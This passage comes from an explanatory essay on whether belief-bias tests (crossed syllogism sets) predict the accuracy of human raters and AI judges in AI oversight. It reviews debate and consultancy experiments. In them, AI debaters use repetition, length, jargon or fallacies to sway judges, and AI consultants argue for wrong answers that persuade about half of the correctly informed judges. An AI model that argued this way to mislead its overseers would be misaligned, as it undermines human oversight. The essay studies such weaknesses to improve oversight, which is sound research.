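| Using statistics instead of a stereotype | 0.30 |
| Questionnaire on open-minded thinking | 0.28 |
| Choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule | 0.22 |
| Avoiding the gambler's fallacy | −0.03 |

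These four items are only a quarter of a crossed set, so the score, like the one from the Japanese set of valid arguments, mixes reasoning skill with belief bias and a general tendency to give one answer, in this case "invalid".

The students' scores were also unusually spread out, with an average of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.62, compared with about 1.0 if each student's four answers had been unrelated. Many students must have got nearly all or nearly none right. This makes the score reliable (an estimated 0.93), but that reliability could reflect a consistent habit or misunderstanding of what "follows" means.

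Numeracy seems to explain most of what the syllogisms predicted. Erceg and colleagues corrected for measurement error and compared the syllogisms' correlations with other measures before and after controlling for numeracy. The correlation with using statistics instead of a stereotype fell from 0.33 to 0.01, the correlation with the card problem from 0.25 to 0.09, and the correlation with open-minded thinking from 0.32 to 0.14. None of the remaining correlations was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the tempting wrong answer, which is supposed to make such items special, is not why they predict other things. They suspect that all of these tests partly measure a habit of working carefully.

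Correcting for measurement error makes the syllogisms look less useful. The corrected correlations imply that, among students with equal numeracy, the syllogisms correlate about 0.10 with the Cognitive Reflection Test. The published correlations imply a figure of about 0.41 among students with equal numeracy scores. That figure is higher because a four-question test measures numeracy poorly, so students with equal scores still differ in numeracy, and those differences affect both of the other tests. A developer who finds that a crossed set adds information to a short ability test should check whether a longer ability test would have added the same information.

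The numeracy test and the syllogisms only partly measure the same thing, however. Their corrected correlation was 0.68, so numeracy accounts for a little under half of the variation in syllogism scores. The remaining variation did not help predict the other tasks, but none of those tasks asked students to evaluate an argument. A signed belief index from a full crossed set might also behave differently, because it removes general accuracy and leaves only the effect of belief. Such an index is harder to measure precisely, though, as the earlier discussion of reliability showed.

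### Judging realistic arguments

The Argument Evaluation Test, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced in 1997, comes closer to a rater's work. Participants first say how far they agree with statements about social and political issues. Later they read about a fictional person called Dale, who holds one of these opinions and gives a reason for it. A critic objects and Dale replies. Participants must assume that the facts in the exchange are correct and rate the strength of Dale's reply. Experts rate the same replies.

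For each person, the researchers then estimate two weights, b and c, in the equation

rating = a + b × (experts' rating) + c × (person's agreement with Dale's opinion).

The weight b measures how closely the person's ratings follow the quality of the reply, and c measures how much their own opinion affects those ratings. They resemble the validity index and the belief index, but the arguments are informal and the answer key comes from experts instead of logic. The test also handles divisive topics well, because each person's own answers determine which items conflict with their beliefs.

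Stanovich and West found that people who scored higher on questionnaires about open-minded thinking followed argument quality more closely on the Argument Evaluation Test. That is encouraging for screening with that test, but less so for screening with syllogisms, because syllogism scores correlated only 0.28 with open-minded thinking in the Zagreb study. A developer who wants to screen for attention to argument quality might do better to use the Argument Evaluation Test, although its topics need regular updating as people's opinions change.

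Researchers who study false news have found that people who score higher on analytic thinking, mostly measured with versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, are usually better at telling true headlines from false ones. The link to syllogism scores is weaker because it is indirect. If the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated 0.25 with recognising false headlines, and syllogism scores were related to this skill only through their 0.55 correlation with that test, they would correlate 0.55 × 0.25, or about 0.14, with the skill. Judging headlines also differs from judging arguments, because someone can recognise a false headline by knowing the news. That is close to judging an argument by whether its conclusion is true, which is the habit a crossed set is meant to detect.

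### What predicted accuracy in oversight experiments

Oversight is harder for a judge than evaluating syllogisms because the arguments are long, the judge often lacks expert knowledge, and the writer may be trying to win. Three recent experiments with such tasks recorded information about each judge that could be compared with the judge's accuracy.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In most debates, one side tried to sway the judge by returning repeatedly to its opening facts, writing at greater length, using professional-sounding jargon, or committing a logical fallacy. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. On average, these tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

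The fallacies come closest to what a crossed set measures. They moved verdicts by 7.1 points, but only 76 people saw them and the interval runs from −3.9 to 18.0, so the experiment doesn't establish that fallacies on their own swayed anyone. The debates were also not typical, because Liu and colleagues rewrote each one until the tactic changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges.

Of the people who read a debate with a tactic in it, 88 could say afterwards which side had used one. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers, so they seem to have resisted the tactic. But they were right about the culprit about as often as the others (52% and 51%). The side using the tactic was telling the truth in half of the debates, so avoiding that side didn't help. This is the same problem as overcorrection on a crossed set.

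Accuracy in this experiment would have been hard to predict from any skill. Participants chose the right suspect about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance. Each person judged only one debate, and a single answer is a poor measure of a person's ability. Accuracy also varied greatly with the story. Among people who explained their choice, 72% were right about a missing quarterback and 29% about a missing briefcase. All nine people who based their verdict on a contradiction in somebody's account were right, but they had all read the quarterback story, so their success is weak evidence that a test of reasoning would predict accuracy.

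Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, selected judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. They chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, either after a debate between two AI models or after talking to a single AI consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates and 60.0% after consultations.

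In the debates, mainstream judges were right 71% of the time and sceptics 69%. The groups are small, so if the true figure for sceptics is 69%, the figure for mainstream judges could plausibly be between about 61% and 79%. Still, the results give no sign that a developer would get better verdicts by choosing judges with mainstream beliefs.

The consultations revealed a weakness that a crossed set of syllogisms would probably miss. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, judges kept the right answer only 49% of the time. The others gave up a belief too easily, whereas belief bias makes people hold on to one. The nearest equivalent on a crossed set is accepting an invalid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, and people accepted only 6% to 13% of those in the 1983 experiments. Because nearly everyone gets these items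 right, they can't be used to identify the people whom a fluent consultant would persuade.

The third experiment allowed more time for checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got research suggestions from GPT-4. Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it.

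The table shows what the three experiments found about judges' characteristics.

| Characteristic | Experiment | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of judging or taking part in debates | Liu and colleagues | No clear relation |
| Familiarity with detective stories | Liu and colleagues | 42% right with high familiarity, 58% with low |
| High confidence in the verdict | Liu and colleagues | Right less than half the time |
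| Mainstream or sceptical beliefs | Rahman and colleagues | 71% and 69% right after debates |
| Medical, legal or invented-language experience | Recchia and colleagues | No clear relation |
| Native-level English | Recchia and colleagues | No clear relation overall |

Native-level English predicted better answers in the second of Recchia and colleagues' two groups, but this is weak evidence because the group had only 39 people and the analysis was exploratory. Liu and colleagues found that people who knew detective stories well did poorly, but this could also be chance, since they tested many such relationships.

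The results show that a developer can't replace a good reasoning test with a question about experience or confidence. They don't show that such a test would fail, because none of these characteristics is a tested reasoning skill and most are people's own reports about their experience.

The freelancers' results suggest that judges may differ too little in accuracy for any test to be much use. Their average accuracy was 73% with the research suggestions and 74% without, and the standard deviation between people was 6 points in one group and 4 in the other. If everyone had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The true figure is somewhat lower because some questions were much harder than others. The real differences in accuracy between these people must therefore have been small. They had all completed a short version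 of the task before, which may have removed the weakest candidates.

Overall accuracy may also be the wrong thing to predict. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who always accepted its answer would have caught no errors but still scored slightly higher than the average person who researched each question. A test that predicted overall accuracy in this setting might select people who are willing to defer. For oversight, the developer needs to know how often each judge rejects wrong answers and how often they accept right ones.

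### Whether crossed scores predict an AI judge's grading

Developers usually justify an AI judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow terms from the social sciences to explain what this leaves out. Agreement with an existing measure is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not also pick up something it shouldn't, and predictive validity means that it predicts relevant outcomes. ("Validity" here is the social scientists' term for a good measurement and has nothing to do with valid arguments.)

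Convergent evidence depends on the quality of the human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers used SummEval, a well-known collection of rated summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored each for fluency from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked AI judges to score summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or to choose between two, and some changed the definition of fluency or left it out. These differences make correlations between the AI judges' scores and the original ratings hard to interpret. AI judges also tend to confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

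A crossed set tests an AI judge's discriminant validity by showing whether its verdicts on reasoning also depend on the truth of the conclusion. Failing the test reveals a fault, but a judge that passes on syllogisms could still fail on essays or proofs. No study seems to have measured performance on both syllogisms and longer arguments in enough models to calculate a correlation. Current leading models make very few mistakes on short syllogisms, yet they differ widely in how many flawed maths solutions with correct answers they catch. If every model scores close to 100% on the syllogisms, the scores can't predict those differences.

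Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had the largest belief index of the five models in the earlier table. As a judge of the COVID-19 debates, it was right 70.7% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (69.8%) and the human judges (70.1%). When it consulted a single AI instead, its accuracy was 19 points lower, about 52%. Debate may make up for a judge's bias by supplying objections the judge wouldn't have looked for. But this is only one model, and its low accuracy with a consultant may have nothing to do with belief bias.

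The detective debates show that a judge can do well against ordinary arguments and still do badly against arguments written to win. Liu and colleagues publish the verdicts of their six AI judges on every debate. GPT-5.4 chose the right suspect in all four debates without tactics, but in only 9 of 32 debates in which the side accusing the innocent suspect used a tactic. The second figure exaggerates GPT-5.4's weakness, because the researchers kept only tactics that had changed at least one model's verdict.

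A model's accuracy as a judge also depends on its prompt. Rahman and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the debates from 69.8% to 77.3% by telling it to judge as a particular person, with that person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters also knew about this persona, accuracy was 78.5%. A crossed score measured with one prompt may therefore predict little about how the same model judges with another prompt.

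For AI judges, though, a developer rarely needs to predict how well the judge will grade, because the developer can measure it directly. The judge can grade a thousand examples of the real task, some with known errors planted in them, for little more than the cost of preparing the examples. The crossed set is then useful mainly for finding out why a judge makes mistakes.

### What a developer would gain by selecting

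Testing human raters on real work costs more than testing AI judges, so it matters more that the screening scores predict how well human raters will perform. The gain from selection depends on the correlation between test score and later performance, how many candidates would be adequate without screening, and how selective the developer can be.

Suppose that half of all candidates would make adequate raters, that the correlation is 0.3, and that scores and performance both follow bell-shaped curves. A candidate whose score is x standard deviations above average is then adequate with probability

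Φ(0.3x / √(1 − 0.3²)),

where Φ is the normal-curve function used earlier. The probability is 50% for an average score, 62% for a score one standard deviation above average, and 74% for a score two above. Averaged over the top 30% of scorers, it is about 64%.

So if 100 people apply and the developer hires the top 30, about 19 of them will be adequate. Hiring 30 people at random would give 15. The developer gains about four adequate raters but turns away about 31 other adequate applicants.

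| Correlation with performance | Adequate among the top 30% | Adequate among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 84% |

A correlation of 0.3 is probably optimistic. In the Zagreb study, syllogism scores reached a correlation of 0.30 with only one of the other tasks on biased thinking, and the students took all the tests in a single session. Work on real arguments, weeks later, is less similar to solving syllogisms than those tasks were. A short test also lowers the observed correlation. With the reliability of 0.36 from the earlier example, a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.18, and about 58% of the people hired would be adequate.

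A developer who already gives candidates an ability test should count only what the crossed set adds. If each test correlates 0.3 with performance and the two correlate 0.5 with each other, roughly as the Zagreb results suggest, their best combination correlates 0.35 with performance. The share of adequate raters then rises from 64% to about 66%, which is less than one more adequate rater among 30 hires.

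These small gains can still be worthwhile when testing takes little time and a bad rater does lasting damage. Testing 100 candidates for 30 minutes each takes 50 hours of their time, which is easier to justify if the people hired will work for a year than if they will work for a week.

Instead of selecting raters, one can hire more of them per item. Suppose half of raters are adequate and right 80% of the time, and the rest are right 60% of the time. A randomly chosen rater is then right 70% of the time, and one selected by a test with a correlation of 0.3 is right about 73% of the time. A majority vote of three randomly chosen raters is right about 78% of the time if their errors are independent. Voting costs three times as much per label, but it requires no test and rejects no one.

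Voting doesn't correct a bias that raters share, and can make it worse. In the third of the 1983 experiments, students accepted 67% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. A majority of three such students would accept about 75%. Selecting raters with a small belief index could help in such cases. This is the best argument for using a crossed set over a general ability test, but it assumes that a rater's belief index would be similar on the job, which nobody seems to have measured.

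### What selection costs

Hiring the top 30% on any test requires more than three applicants per place. Finding that many is easy for general work advertised online and much harder for cardiologists. If 20 specialists are available and 15 are needed, the developer can reject at most a quarter. With a correlation of 0.3, that would raise the share of adequate raters from 50% to only about 55%. Training or closer checking is probably a better use of the money.

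A screen can also unintentionally narrow the range of viewpoints among raters, which can matter even when the task is factual. In the experiment on COVID-19 claims, sceptics judged debates about as accurately as mainstream believers did. A screen that happened to remove most sceptics would therefore have lost raters who were likely to notice different weaknesses, with no clear gain in accuracy.

Education is one way this could happen. People who have taken a course in logic or mathematics have practised telling "follows" from "true", and those who haven't may need only a few worked examples. Language is another, because someone can be fluent in English and still read "some" or "if" differently from the person who wrote the answer key. Participants in the detective experiment were all fluent in English, but they lived in 35 countries, with large groups in South Africa, Egypt and Poland.

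Even a moderate difference of this kind has a large effect at a strict cutoff. Suppose two groups are equally good at the job, but unfamiliar wording lowers the second group's scores by half a standard deviation. A cutoff that admits 30% of the first group would then admit about 15% of the second. The developer would reject a larger share of the second group for a reason unrelated to their work. Checking items for such differences, offering practice, and translating the test all reduce the problem, but they add to the cost of a screen whose benefit is uncertain.

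### An experiment that would settle the question

To find out whether crossed scores predict rating work, a developer would need to test candidates and hire all of them. Studying only the people who passed would hide most of the relation, because their scores would all be similar. The people who assign and check the work should not know the scores.

Each candidate would take a crossed set with at least 20 items per combination, a good general ability test, and a short test of reading in the working language, then do several weeks of realistic rating. The rating work should include solutions, essays and debates with known flaws, and all four combinations of good or bad reasoning and right or wrong conclusions wherever the task allows. Some of the arguments should come from a capable model that is trying to mislead. The main outcomes would be how many flawed arguments each rater accepts, how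 many good ones they reject, and how much the conclusion affects either rate. Each rater needs to judge at least a hundred arguments, since one verdict per person was too few in the detective experiment.

About 85 raters would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. Testing whether the crossed set improves on the ability test would be more useful, but detecting an improvement from 0.30 to 0.35 would take about 230 raters.

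Showing that selection improves labels is harder still. The developer could choose one team by crossed scores, another by ability scores and a third at random, give them the same work, train a reward model on each team's labels, and compare the results on arguments with a trusted answer key. With the accuracies assumed above, the selected team would be right 73% of the time and the random team 70%. Raters within each team vary so much that the developer would need nearly 200 people per team to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if it measured each person's accuracy perfectly. The expense may be one reason nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

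A developer who already screens raters can collect some evidence far more cheaply. They could hire a few randomly chosen candidates who score below the cutoff, give them the same work as everyone else with extra checking, and after a few months compare their errors with those of the raters who passed. If they accept no more bad arguments than the others, the developer should lower the cutoff or drop the test.
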